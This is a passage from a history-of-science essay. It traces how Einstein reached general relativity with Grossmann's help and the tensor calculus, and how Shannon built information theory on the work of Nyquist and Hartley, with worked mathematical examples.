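One function of position was enough for Einstein's static theory, but rotation requires more. If the rim of a spinning disk moves at 60% of the speed of light, an observer who is not rotating will find that measuring rods laid along the rim shrink to 80% of their length, but rods laid along the radius do not. It therefore takes 1.25 times as many rods to go around the rim, and someone on the disk who counts them will find a circumference about 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14. If rotation is equivalent to a kind of gravitational field, then gravity can change geometry. In coordinates that rotate with angular speed ω, the coefficient of dt² in the formula above becomes −(c² − ω²r²), where r is the distance from the axis, and new terms appear that multiply dt by dx and dy. A general field might need ten coefficients, one for each product of two of the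 four coordinate differences, including squares.

Einstein noticed that such a formula resembles the one Carl Friedrich Gauss had used for curved surfaces, which Einstein knew from lectures at the Zurich polytechnic (now ETH). He could not write down a law by which matter determines the ten coefficients. In 1955 he recalled the question as a purely mathematical one, whether there are differential equations for the coefficients that keep their form under every change of coordinates. When he moved back to Zurich in August 1912, he took it to Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was now a professor of geometry at ETH.

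### From Gauss to the tensor calculus

Gauss had shown how to do geometry on a curved surface using only measurements made within it. If u and v are any two coordinates on the surface, the distance ds between neighbouring points satisfies

ds² = E du² + 2F du dv + G dv²,

where E, F and G may vary from place to place. These three functions make up the metric. On a globe of radius R, with latitude λ and longitude φ in radians, a small step north has length R dλ. A small step east has length R cos λ dφ, because the circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. By Pythagoras's theorem,

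ds² = R² dλ² + R² cos²λ dφ².

On the Earth, a degree of longitude is therefore about 111 km long at the equator and 56 km at latitude 60°.

Gauss defined curvature by comparing a surface with spheres in the surrounding space, then proved that the metric alone determines it. For a metric of the form ds² = du² + f(u)² dφ², the curvature is −f″/f. On a globe of radius R, u is the distance along a meridian from the equator and f = R cos(u/R), so the curvature is 1/R² everywhere. On a cylinder, f is constant and the curvature is zero, which is why one can roll a sheet of paper into a cylinder without stretching it.

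Bernhard Riemann extended the metric to any number of dimensions in an 1854 lecture, published in 1868. In n dimensions the metric has n(n + 1)/2 components, which makes three on a surface and ten in four-dimensional spacetime. A single number gives the curvature at a point on a surface, but four dimensions require 20, the independent components of what is now called the Riemann tensor.

Laws of physics usually contain derivatives, which cause problems in general coordinates. Suppose a traveller on a globe of radius 1 heads north at speed 1. The latitude λ increases at a constant rate of 1, so the derivative of that rate is zero. But one can also label the points by their height above the plane of the equator, h = sin λ. The height increases at the rate cos λ = √(1 − h²), which is 1 at the equator and falls to 0 at the pole. The derivative of this rate with respect to h is −h/√(1 − h²), which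 is −1 at latitude 45°. The journey is the same, so the non-zero derivative comes from the choice of labels.

In 1869 Elwin Bruno Christoffel showed how to remove this effect. He built quantities, now called Christoffel symbols and written Γ, from the metric and its first derivatives. The covariant derivative of a vector is its ordinary derivative plus Γ times the vector. For motion along a single coordinate line on the globe, Γ is half the derivative of the metric coefficient g, divided by g. With latitude as the coordinate, g = 1, so Γ = 0 and the covariant derivative is zero. With height as the coordinate, g = 1/(1 − h²), so Γ = h/(1 − h²). Multiplying Γ by the rate √(1 − h²) gives h/√(1 − h²), which cancels the ordinary derivative, so the covariant derivative is again zero.

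The same cancellation happens in general. To convert a vector to new coordinates, one multiplies its components by derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. These multipliers also vary from place to place, so differentiating the converted vector produces an unwanted term. The Christoffel symbols gain an extra term under the same change of coordinates, which cancels the unwanted one. The result is a tensor, an array of components that converts by multiplication alone. If all the components of a tensor are zero in one coordinate system, they are zero in every other, so an equation between tensors that holds in one coordinate system holds in all of them.

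The covariant derivative also detects real geometrical change that ordinary derivatives miss. If an arrow of length 1 points north at every point of the globe, its components do not change as one moves east, so its ordinary derivative in that direction is zero. But because the meridians converge, its covariant derivative has an eastward component of −tan λ at latitude λ. This is zero at the equator, where neighbouring meridians are parallel, and grows in size towards the poles.

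Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro developed these rules into a general calculus in the 1880s, and in 1901 he and his former student Tullio Levi-Civita published a long account of it at the request of the mathematician Felix Klein. They called it the absolute differential calculus, and it later became known as tensor calculus. *On the history of Levi-Civita's parallel transport* (Iurato, 2016) reports that other mathematicians received it coldly and that Levi-Civita turned mainly to mechanics and mathematical physics.

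### The Zurich Notebook

Einstein's calculations from the summer of 1912 to the spring of 1913 survive in a notebook found among his papers after his death. The historian of science Norton, who has published a page-by-page tour of the notebook, notes that the first pages on gravitation are elementary. Einstein writes down the ten-component metric and asks beginner's questions about which expressions keep their form when the coordinates change. He also uses the path of a single particle to work out how the energy and momentum of a cloud of dust change in a gravitational field. He is unsure whether the resulting operator is valid in all coordinates, so he tries it on the metric, gets zero as he should, and writes "Stimmt" (correct). Grossmann later proved that the operator is a covariant derivative of the kind found in Ricci's calculus.

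Einstein could work out by physical reasoning how matter moves in a given gravitational field, but he still had no law for how matter produces the field. Later in his notebook, the Riemann tensor appears beside the name of Grossmann, who had searched the literature and found the work of Riemann, Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita. In October 1912 Einstein wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained enormous respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had previously considered pure luxury.

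The Riemann tensor has too many components to set equal to the ten that describe the energy, momentum and stress of matter. Summing over two of its indices gives the Ricci tensor, which has ten. Einstein's law of gravity also had to reduce to Newton's in weak fields, where Poisson's equation, ∇²Φ = 4πGρ, relates the gravitational potential Φ to the density of matter ρ. In a weak field, the Ricci tensor contains four kinds of second-derivative terms, one of which resembles the left side of Poisson's equation. Einstein wrote beside the other three that they "should vanish".

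They do vanish in what physicists now call harmonic coordinates. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, reconstructs what happened next. Let h_μν be the small difference between the metric and its values in special relativity, T_μν the energy, momentum and stress of matter, and κ a constant. The candidate law for weak fields is then

□h_μν = −2κT_μν,

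where □ is the spacetime version of ∇². The harmonic condition is that the divergence of h_μν equals half the gradient of its trace h (the sum of its diagonal entries, with a change of sign for time). Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of T_μν to be zero. By the candidate law, □ applied to the divergence of h_μν must then be zero too, and by the harmonic condition so must the gradient of □h. Hence □h is constant. But □h = −2κT, where T is the trace of T_μν, so T is constant as well. For dust, T is minus the density. Matter would need to have the same density everywhere, and the theory could not describe even a single star.

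Einstein's remedy was to replace h_μν on the left with h_μν − ½η_μν h, where η_μν is the metric of special relativity. The harmonic condition then makes the divergence of the left side zero, and the density is free to vary. He gave up this equation in the notebook, although it is the weak-field form of the equations he published three years later.

Einstein next tried another expression that Grossmann had extracted from the Ricci tensor, which keeps its form only under coordinate changes that preserve volume. He dropped that one too, but returned to it in November 1915, so historians call it the November tensor. In mid-1913 he and Grossmann published their *Entwurf* ("outline") of a theory of gravitation, in which every equation held in all coordinates except the law by which matter produces the gravitational field. They could guarantee only that this law kept its form under linear changes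 of coordinates, which do not include rotation or acceleration. According to *Einstein's Research Notes on a Generalized Theory of Relativity*, an editorial note in the published edition of his papers, the theory otherwise had virtually all the elements of general relativity.

### Why they rejected the right equations

Einstein later gave two reasons for rejecting the equations. On 28 November 1915 he told Sommerfeld that he and Grossmann had considered them three years earlier, without the extra trace term, and had wrongly concluded that they did not give Newton's theory as an approximation. In a letter of 10 December to his friend Michele Besso, quoted in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (2016), he said that he and Grossmann had believed the equations violated the conservation laws.

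In the weak-field calculation, conservation forces the density to be constant if the trace term is left out. Including the term satisfies conservation but makes space around a mass slightly curved. Einstein's work in Prague had convinced him, wrongly, that weak, unchanging fields leave space flat and affect only the time component of the metric. Correcting this mistake has little effect on the predicted motion of planets. At the surface of the Sun, the spatial part of the metric differs from its flat value by about four parts in a million. The effect on a slowly moving planet is smaller still, because it is multiplied by the square of the ratio of the planet's speed to the speed of light. This factor is about one in a hundred million for the Earth. As Straumann notes, Einstein had warned in a Prague paper that the assumption of flat space might be wrong, since it fails on a rotating disk.

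Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, put more weight on how Einstein used coordinates. Physicists today choose convenient coordinates when they compare general relativity with Newton's theory, and the choice does not affect the general law. Einstein used a condition on the coordinates to delete terms from the equations and treated the shortened equations as the law itself. The law then held only in coordinates that met the condition, and he could not find a condition that gave Newton's theory, conserved energy and momentum, and still allowed accelerated frames. Janssen and Renn doubt that he noticed the conflict between flat space and the harmonic condition, although they agree that his belief in flat space ruled out the trace term.

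Norton disagrees about the coordinates. He thinks Einstein understood that the conditions were a free choice, but wrongly treated coordinate systems as if they existed physically in their own right. Janssen and Renn concede that the evidence makes it hard to decide between the two readings, and that their account of Einstein's later work is compatible with either. On both readings, Einstein's mistake was about what the mathematics meant physically.

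That confusion soon led Einstein to an argument against any law valid in all coordinates. He considered a region of spacetime that contains no matter, a "hole", and a metric that solves the equations. He changed the coordinates only inside the hole, then read the new components of the metric as functions of the old coordinates. If the equations hold in all coordinates, this second metric is also a solution, with the same matter outside the hole. Einstein concluded that such equations could not determine the gravitational field. He later recognised that the two solutions describe the same physical situation in different ways, and wrote to Besso in January 1916 that everything in the argument had been correct except the conclusion. He formulated the argument only after finishing the *Entwurf*, so it cannot explain why he originally rejected such equations, but it gave him a reason not to reconsider.

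### The return

In *To Arnold Sommerfeld*, Einstein (1915) gave three reasons why the *Entwurf* theory failed. The gravitational field in a rotating frame did not satisfy its equations. The theory made the closest point of Mercury's orbit advance by 18 seconds of arc per century, when the observed figure was about 45. And a 1914 argument meant to single out the equations permitted almost any others. Besso had noticed the problem with rotation two years earlier, but Einstein had ignored his warning.

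On 4 November 1915 Einstein presented the Berlin Academy with equations based on the Riemann tensor. The old difficulty about constant T was still there, and for a short time he accepted it as an interesting restriction on theories of matter. Later that month he calculated Mercury's orbit and obtained the right advance, 43 seconds per century. The same calculation showed him that space is curved even in a weak, unchanging field, which removed his objection to the trace term. By the end of November he had the final equations, in modern notation

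R_μν − ½g_μν R = κT_μν,

where g_μν is the metric, R_μν the Ricci tensor and R its trace.

Historians disagree about what led Einstein to his 1915 field equations. On the usual account, which Norton has defended, he gave up trying to build equations from physical requirements and returned to the mathematics he had abandoned. Einstein described it that way too, telling Sommerfeld that he had seen a solution could come only through the general theory of covariants. Janssen and Renn argue that he kept his physical approach and changed only how he represented the gravitational field. In the *Entwurf* he had used the derivatives of the metric, and in 1915 he replaced them with the Christoffel symbols. When he put these into the formalism he had built for the *Entwurf*, the physical requirements led him to the equations he already knew from the notebook. Janssen and Renn call their evidence strong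 but largely circumstantial. *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) concludes that he used both strategies. Even on Janssen and Renn's account, the mathematics seems to have played some role, because without the notebook Einstein would have had less reason to trust the result.

### Which side waited

Whether the definition can be written without tensor calculus depends on the part of the theory. Einstein could use ordinary partial derivatives to state the requirement that the law keep its form in all coordinates, and he found the law of motion for matter before he knew the calculus. But he could not tell whether any expression built from second derivatives of the metric would meet the requirement, a question Riemann and Christoffel had already answered. Once known, the expression can be written out in full without tensor notation, but it is so long that Einstein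 broke off one such calculation in the notebook as too involved. The calculus was therefore needed mainly to establish that a suitable law exists and to make calculation manageable.

A relativistic theory of gravitation did not require curved geometry. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström constructed one in flat spacetime with a single potential, and in 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker rewrote it using the Ricci calculus. The theory was consistent but empirically wrong. It predicts that the Sun does not bend starlight and that the advance of Mercury's orbit is −1/6 of the value in general relativity, which is in the wrong direction.

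Some earlier attempts failed on problems that the calculus helps to solve. Abraham's four-dimensional vectors broke down as soon as c varied, a situation that general coordinates with a varying metric are designed to handle. Einstein's own static theory had only one function and could not treat rotation. After 1912 Einstein had the calculus, but he still made modelling errors about flat space, the meaning of coordinates and which quantity represents the field.

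Einstein's ignorance of the contracted Bianchi identity did matter. The identity states that the divergence of R_μν − ½g_μν R is zero for every metric, so the final equations guarantee conservation of energy and momentum without further conditions. It was already in the mathematical literature, but Straumann notes that Einstein did not know it even in November 1915. With it, he and Grossmann could have seen at once which combination to put on the left side of the equations, though they would still have had to accept that space is curved.

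The mathematics that general relativity needed existed before physics had a use for it. The theory came 61 years after Riemann's lecture, 46 after Christoffel's paper and 14 after the survey by Ricci and Levi-Civita. In 1901 the geometer Luigi Bianchi called Ricci's calculus useful but not indispensable. Nobody asked the physical question in a form that called for this mathematics until Einstein began to think about gravity in 1907. He met the calculus five years later and had the theory three years after that, only eight years after he began.

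Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus was not quite finished, however. According to Sauer, the Ricci tensor appears in a 1904 paper by Ricci but not in the 1901 survey, so Grossmann may have found it independently. Grossmann also introduced mixed tensors, which combine the two kinds of index that Ricci and Levi-Civita had kept apart, and extended the word "tensor" to arrays with any number of indices. These additions extended an existing method, but the geometrical idea that most textbooks now put at the centre of the theory did not yet exist in any form.

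### Parallel transport

That idea is a rule for carrying an arrow along a path on a curved surface without turning it. Suppose a walker goes from the equator to the North Pole with an arrow pointing north, straight ahead. The walker then goes down the meridian 90° to the east of the first without turning the arrow, so it now points to the walker's left, which is east. It still points east after the walker goes west along the equator to the starting point. The arrow began pointing north, so it has rotated by a right angle even though the walker never turned it. On a globe of radius 1, the curvature is 1 and the path encloses one eighth of the total area of 4π, so the angle of rotation, π/2, equals the curvature multiplied by the enclosed area.

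An arrow is carried parallel to itself along a path when its covariant derivative along the path is zero. Christoffel could have said this in 1869, but the covariant derivative had grown out of algebra, and neither he nor Ricci interpreted it this way. Levi-Civita published the idea of parallel transport in 1917. He pictured the curved space inside a flat space of higher dimension and required the arrow to change only at right angles to the curved space at each small step. Iurato traces this to Levi-Civita's training in mechanics, where a smooth surface pushes on a sliding body only at right angles to the surface. Iurato shows from the paper's introduction that Levi-Civita wanted a simpler way to calculate curvature, and that others connected his idea with the covariant derivative afterwards. Many textbooks instead state that he wanted a geometrical meaning for the covariant derivative.

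Like several other theories, general relativity prompted new mathematics, in this case the work on parallel transport. Levi-Civita wrote that the use of the Riemann tensor in questions of such general interest had led him to look for a simpler way to introduce it. Gerhard Hessenberg's related paper, finished in June 1916, also began by mentioning relativity. Jan Schouten arrived at parallel transport independently in 1918, the same year Hermann Weyl defined it without using a metric. Weyl's more general structure, an affine connection, specifies which directions at neighbouring points count as parallel but need not define lengths.

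### The story of Newstein

Stachel (2006), in *The Story of Newstein*, argues that the affine connection was defined too late to help Einstein, who was forced into a long detour without it. He maintains that mathematicians had everything they needed to define it by the last third of the nineteenth century. Riemann had shown how to build a geometry from infinitesimal neighbourhoods, and Hermann Grassmann had studied parallelism without lengths in flat spaces of any dimension. Stachel imagines a mathematician, Weylmann, who defines the affine connection around 1880, and a physicist, Newstein, who uses it to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity.

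The rewriting is simple. In Newton's theory a falling body obeys d²xⁱ/dt² = gⁱ, where gⁱ is the gravitational acceleration in direction i. Move the right side to the left and rename it:

d²xⁱ/dt² + Γⁱ_tt = 0, with Γⁱ_tt = −gⁱ.

Newton's equation for a freely falling body, d²xⁱ/dt² = gⁱ, has the form of the equation for a straightest path in spacetime, with a connection Γ whose only nonzero components are Γⁱ_tt = −gⁱ. In a frame with acceleration A, gⁱ becomes gⁱ − Aⁱ. A connection should change in this way, unlike a force, because it picks up an extra term when the coordinates change. In a freely falling lift, Γ is zero. No choice of frame can remove the difference in gravity between one place and another, which causes the tides and is the curvature of the connection. Poisson's equation becomes R_tt = 4πGρ. Space remains flat and time absolute, and only the connection is curved. Élie Cartan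 published such a theory in 1923, eight years after general relativity.

In Stachel's fable, Einstein reads about this in 1907. He already knows that gravity is a connection, and needs only to make it compatible with the measurements of space and time in special relativity. Stachel names two errors Einstein would have avoided. He would have taken the Christoffel symbols, which are the components of the connection, as the gravitational field from the start. He would also have known that space can become flat in the Newtonian limit while the connection stays curved, so he would not have used flat space as a test that eliminated the Ricci tensor. In *Einstein's Intuition* (2006), Stachel adds that a different approximation method might even show that Einstein was right to expect flat space.

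Hessenberg, Levi-Civita and Schouten found parallel transport quickly once they had a reason to look, which supports the claim that it could have been found earlier. The same claim about Weyl's connection is more doubtful. The historian Erhard Scholz, whose criticism Stachel prints, thinks Grassmann's flat spaces and Riemann's curved ones were far apart conceptually, and he finds no real candidate for Weylmann. Stachel concedes that Scholz makes a strong case on this point, but still thinks a direct route from Riemann to Levi-Civita was more likely than the one through physics. It is also unclear who would have cared about Newstein's theory. Even in the fable, it has no new physical consequences and physicists largely ignore it, much as most mathematicians ignored Ricci's calculus.

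Einstein corrected both errors in November 1915 without the concept of a connection. The Christoffel symbols were already in his notebook, and he wrote that the formulas of the existing calculus made them the more obvious choice. He could also have calculated the path of a slow planet in 1912 and found that curved space is compatible with the Newtonian limit. The concept of a connection would have made these points easier to see and might have shortened the delay by a year or two, but the evidence does not show that Einstein needed it. Stachel's stronger claim, that its absence was an insurmountable obstacle, applies only to the mathematically most direct route.

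The connection alone would not obviously have resolved Einstein's difficulties with coordinates and conservation, which Janssen and Renn consider central. Newstein's theory might have helped more. Its equations also hold in all coordinates, so the hole argument applies to them too. Physicists who believed that Newton's laws determine the planets' motions would have had a strong reason to look for the flaw in the argument before Einstein encountered it.

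## Nyquist, Hartley and Shannon's theory of information

Unlike the theories of Kolmogorov and Einstein, Claude Shannon's theory of information needed little mathematics beyond logarithms and elementary probability, which were more than two centuries old. Shannon built on an incomplete theory of information by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, who both worked in the Bell telephone system.

### Counting signals

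In 1924 Nyquist wanted to know how fast a telegraph line could carry "intelligence", the word he used for what messages convey. A telegraph sends signal elements of equal length, each with one of m current values. If a character consists of n elements, there are mⁿ possible characters. Nyquist compared systems that offer the same number of characters, which keeps n log m constant. Since the speed is proportional to 1/n, it follows that

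W = K log m,

where W is the number of characters sent in a given time and K is a constant that depends on how quickly the elements follow one another. Going from two current values to four doubles the speed, but doubling it again takes sixteen. Nyquist used the formula to judge whether telegraph companies would gain by adding current values.

Hartley had a more general aim. According to Lundheim's *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"*, Hartley's *Transmission of Information* (1928) was the first paper to explicitly pose the problem of measuring how much information different systems can transmit. Its abstract describes the measure as based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". Hartley began from the idea that each choice of a symbol eliminates the others. In his example, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*, the first word of "Apples are red"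 eliminates other fruit and the third eliminates other colours, while the size of the apples remains unspecified.

With s symbols to choose from, there are sⁿ possible strings of length n. Hartley considered using sⁿ itself as the measure, as *Information*, in the magazine Plus, explains. But people expect a message twice as long to hold twice as much information, and doubling n squares sⁿ. Taking the logarithm solves this:

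H = log sⁿ = n log s.

If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible results and give 10 bits, while twenty have more than a million and give 20 bits.

Neither formula accounts for how often each symbol occurs. By Hartley's measure, a Q in an English telegram counts for as much as an E. Nyquist remarked that a formula for codes with characters of different lengths would require an assumption about how frequent the characters are. He left frequencies out of his own formula, but used a table of letter frequencies to compare codes. He calculated that an average letter took 8.45 signal elements in Continental Morse code and 6.14 in a code of his own, which gave the shortest signals to the most common letters.

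The other gap in Nyquist's and Hartley's theories was their treatment of noise. Nyquist knew that interference forces engineers to keep the current values well apart, but, as Lundheim notes, both he and Hartley took the number of distinguishable values as given rather than deriving it from the strength of the signal and the noise. William Tuller, a researcher at MIT, later observed that a channel without noise could carry unlimited information, because a receiver could distinguish currents however small the difference between them. Hartley mistakenly thought the main limit was the blurring of successive symbols into each other, but Nyquist showed in 1928 that engineers can in principle remove this blurring.

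### Entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out to extend the work of Nyquist and Hartley to noise and to the statistical structure of messages. He modelled a source of messages as a random process that produces symbols with known probabilities. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and successive symbols are independent, the entropy of the source, in bits per symbol, is

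H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A symbol with probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits, so rare symbols count for more, and the entropy is the average number of bits per symbol. When s symbols are equally likely, each counts for log₂ s bits, as in Hartley's measure. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula satisfies three plausible requirements for a measure of uncertainty, but he regarded the formula's consequences as its real justification.

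One of Shannon's own examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Hartley's measure gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits per letter, whatever the probabilities. The entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

A simple code achieves this figure by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. A letter then takes 1.75 binary digits on average. The letters need no spaces between them, because no letter's code is the beginning of another's. For instance, the string 0110100 can only mean ACBA.

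This code is exact because every probability is a power of one half. If a source produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, its entropy is about 0.47 bits per letter, but any code that treats the letters one at a time needs at least one digit for each. Coding them in pairs, with 0 for AA, 10 for AB, 110 for BA and 111 for BB, reduces the average to 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per letter. Shannon proved that for independent letters coded in blocks of N, some code averages at most 1/N digits per letter more than the entropy. No code can average fewer digits than the entropy, so the entropy can be described as the average number of bits per letter needed to record the source's output.

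### Typical sequences

The proof depends on a fact about long messages. In 1,000 letters from the four-letter source, there will probably be about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Any particular sequence with exactly those numbers has probability

(1/2)⁵⁰⁰ × (1/4)²⁵⁰ × (1/8)²⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰.

The source could produce 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, but almost all the probability belongs to roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ typical ones, each about equally likely. One can number these typical sequences and record a message by its number, which takes about 1,750 binary digits. The rare exceptions can have longer codes. Hartley's method of counting equally likely possibilities therefore also works for letters with unequal probabilities, when applied to long typical sequences.

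Let p be the probability of the N-letter sequence that the source produces. For any margin δ and risk ε, if N is large enough, then (1/N) log₂(1/p) is within δ of the source's entropy H with probability greater than 1 − ε. When the letters are independent, log₂(1/p) is a sum of one term per letter, each with expected value H. Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713 after his death, implies that the letter frequencies in a long sequence are likely to be close to the letters' probabilities, so the average of these terms is likely to be close to H.

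Shannon also allowed the probability of a letter to depend on what came before it, as in English, where U is very likely after Q. He modeled this with finite-state Markov processes, which mathematicians had already studied extensively. The law of large numbers has to be extended to cover these processes. Shannon used the strong law in an appendix, although his result concerns one large value of N at a time and so requires only the weak law.

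### Sending messages through noise

Suppose a channel carries binary digits and flips each one independently with probability 0.11. It transmits less than 0.89 bits per digit because, as *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* explains, the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the channel flipped half of the digits, the other half would still be right, but only by chance, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

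The right correction is the uncertainty that remains about the transmitted digit once the received digit is known. If 0 and 1 are equally common, this is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits.

Before transmission the uncertainty was 1 bit, so the channel conveys about half a bit per digit. Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the largest such reduction in uncertainty over all possible input sources. For the channel that flips digits, the best input has equally common 0s and 1s, and the capacity is about 0.50 bits per digit.

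By Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, if a source produces information at a rate below the channel's capacity, some code can make the frequency of errors arbitrarily small. If the rate is above the capacity, no code can do this, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the difference between the two.

Shannon's theorem is surprising because it allows a fixed speed, such as 0.45 bits per digit, at any level of reliability, while the obvious protection against noise, repetition, gains reliability by losing speed. Sending each digit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate from 11% to about 3.4%, at a third of the speed. With five repetitions, the error rate is about 1.1%, at a fifth of the speed. Getting the error rate close to zero this way requires a speed close to zero.

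A numerical version of his argument runs as follows. Take blocks of 10,000 digits. The noise flips about 1,100 of them, and the probability that it flips more than 1,200 is below one in a thousand. Fewer than 2⁵²⁹⁵ patterns have 1,200 flips or fewer, so a received block has fewer than 2⁵²⁹⁵ plausible originals, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks. Now pick 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ blocks at random to stand for messages, which gives a rate of 0.45. The receiver looks for a message among the plausible originals. The expected number of wrong messages there is less than

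2⁴⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁵²⁹⁵ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁵.

The chance of confusing one message with another is therefore negligible, and in practice the receiver fails only when the noise flips more than 1,200 digits. Averaged over all random choices of blocks, the failure rate is below one in a thousand. At least one choice must do as well as the average, so a good code exists. Longer blocks reduce the failure rate further and allow transmission rates closer to 0.50.

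Counting also shows why the number of messages cannot be higher. Noise can turn each message into roughly 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ typical received blocks. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ blocks exist, so at most about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages can have sets of received blocks that don't overlap.

Shannon acknowledged that his proof gives no practical way of building a code, but he included one explicit code, found by his colleague Richard Hamming, for a channel that damages at most one digit in every block of seven. A block can arrive in eight ways, intact or with any one of seven digits wrong, and Shannon assumed that these are equally likely. Identifying which happened takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves a capacity of four bits per block. Hamming's code uses four digits for the message and three for checks. Each check digit makes the sum of a certain group of four digits even. The receiver adds up each group again and writes 1 for an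 odd sum and 0 for an even one. The three results, read as a binary number, give the position of the wrong digit, or 0 if there is none.

### Where heavier mathematics came in

Joseph Doob reviewed Shannon's paper and found it "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical", adding that he could not always tell whether Shannon's mathematical intentions were "honorable". Doob's own 1953 book later completed much of the measure-theoretic treatment of random processes. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, quotes the review and concludes that Doob missed both the engineering importance of the work and the new field of mathematics it had opened. Pierce had worked with Shannon at Bell Laboratories and was not a neutral judge. Doob had a point about rigour, since Shannon's proof for noisy channels relies on imprecise terms such as "about" so many sequences and "small" probabilities.

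Several mathematicians gave more rigorous and more general proofs in the 1950s. In 1953 Brockway McMillan extended the result about typical sequences to every stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet. A source is stationary if its probabilities do not change with time, and ergodic if almost every sequence it produces has the same long-run frequencies. Each symbol may depend on the entire past, so a finite list of states may not be enough to describe the source. McMillan instead used a measure on sequences that extend infinitely in both directions, which requires countable additivity. He replaced Bernoulli's law with theorems from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He also used Doob's work on martingales.

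Amiel Feinstein gave a rigorous proof for noisy channels in 1954. He chose messages one at a time, each with its own set of received sequences that it would almost certainly produce, until no more would fit. He showed that the number chosen must be close to what the channel's capacity allows. In 1956 Aleksandr Khinchin combined the approaches of McMillan and Feinstein in a proof for ergodic sources and channels with a limited memory of earlier symbols.

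Measure theory therefore made the theorems more general and their proofs more rigorous. Defining entropy and capacity for the sources and channels in the examples above, and proving the theorems for them, did not require it. Most of the mathematics needed for the general proofs already existed, since George Birkhoff had proved the central theorem of ergodic theory in 1931.

Shannon's second instalment, of October 1948, treats continuously varying signals, such as speech, largely as a limit of the discrete case, dividing the range of possible values into smaller and smaller regions. But specifying an exact voltage would take infinitely many digits, so the entropy in the original sense is infinite. Shannon dealt with this by specifying how faithful a reproduction the recipient requires, which depends on what the recipient wants and cannot be determined mathematically.

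### Other results of 1948

The best-known result for continuous signals is the capacity of a channel with bandwidth W (the width of its range of frequencies), signal power P and noise power N:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second.

Shannon's formula for channel capacity applies to noise that is random at every instant and follows the bell curve. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second.

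Adding noise to the earlier theory almost yields the formula. A channel of bandwidth W can carry 2W independent values per second. The received signal spreads over a range proportional to √(P + N), and noise blurs each value over a range proportional to √N, so the receiver can distinguish about √(1 + P/N) levels. With this number as m, the information per second is 2W log₂ √(1 + P/N), which equals W log₂(1 + P/N). This argument makes the formula plausible but does not prove that any code achieves this rate.

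Several people arrived at this formula or a similar one at about the same time. Tuller derived a version in a 1948 MIT thesis, starting from Nyquist and Hartley and using a mixture of intuition and formal argument. *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948), by the engineer André Clavier, extends Hartley's law to include the signal-to-noise ratio. Clavier and Shannon spoke at the same meeting in New York in December 1947, though neither cited the other in print. Also in 1948, Jacques Laplume published a related formula in France, and Stanford Goldman and C. W. Earp published related work. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* includes an independent derivation of the formula. Shannon learned of Wiener's and Tuller's results only after he had finished his paper.

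Lundheim takes this as evidence that the time was ripe for the formula but not for Shannon's general theory, which he considers ahead of its time, and that distinction seems right. Clavier and Tuller both assumed pulse-code modulation, a new method of converting a continuous signal into a series of digits, and Shannon's paper mentions it in the opening sentence. New engineering systems like this had made a measure of information more urgent. A shared practical problem and a shared starting point in Hartley could therefore explain the overlap in 1948 as easily as any new mathematics could.

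Shannon's treatment of unequal probabilities was also nearly duplicated. Robert Fano's *The Transmission of Information* (1949) calculated the average information per choice among options with arbitrary probabilities, for systems without noise. Shannon acknowledged that Fano had independently found a coding method very similar to one of his own. But none of the other results of 1948 matches the general noisy-channel theorem, and Pierce remembered that Shannon's paper "came as a bomb".

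### Was mathematics missing?

The definition of entropy passes the first check because it uses only probabilities and logarithms. The expression was not new. Shannon pointed out that it has the same form as entropy in statistical mechanics, including the H in Ludwig Boltzmann's H-theorem. Defining capacity also requires finding a maximum, which is ordinary calculus. The noisy-channel theorem needed a new argument, averaging over random codes, but every step uses mathematics that already existed.

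Nyquist and Hartley fell short where probability theory helps, in dealing with unequal frequencies and noise, but the theory was available to them. Nyquist even calculated averages from a table of letter frequencies. He could have asked for the shortest average length that any code can achieve, which would have led him towards entropy. Pierce repeats a story that Thornton Fry, who headed the mathematicians at Bell Laboratories, once told Shannon that Nyquist and Hartley's work was deficient because it ignored noise. Shannon did not recall the conversation, but if it happened, Fry had seen the gap well before 1948.

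Shannon's theory came 235 years after the publication of Bernoulli's law of large numbers, 20 years after Hartley's paper and 15 years after Kolmogorov's axioms. The law of large numbers had been available for so long that its absence cannot explain the delay.

A better candidate is the decision to treat messages as random. People do not choose their words at random, and Hartley described a person who deliberately selects each symbol. Shannon took the view of the designer, who does not know which message someone will send and has to build a system that works for all of them. To show that a random process can imitate a language, Shannon produced samples of artificial English. For one, he opened a book at random, wrote down a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter appeared and recorded the letter after it, then repeated the procedure. Samples that took account of longer sequences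 looked more like English, and one built from pairs of words contains the phrase "attack on an English writer".

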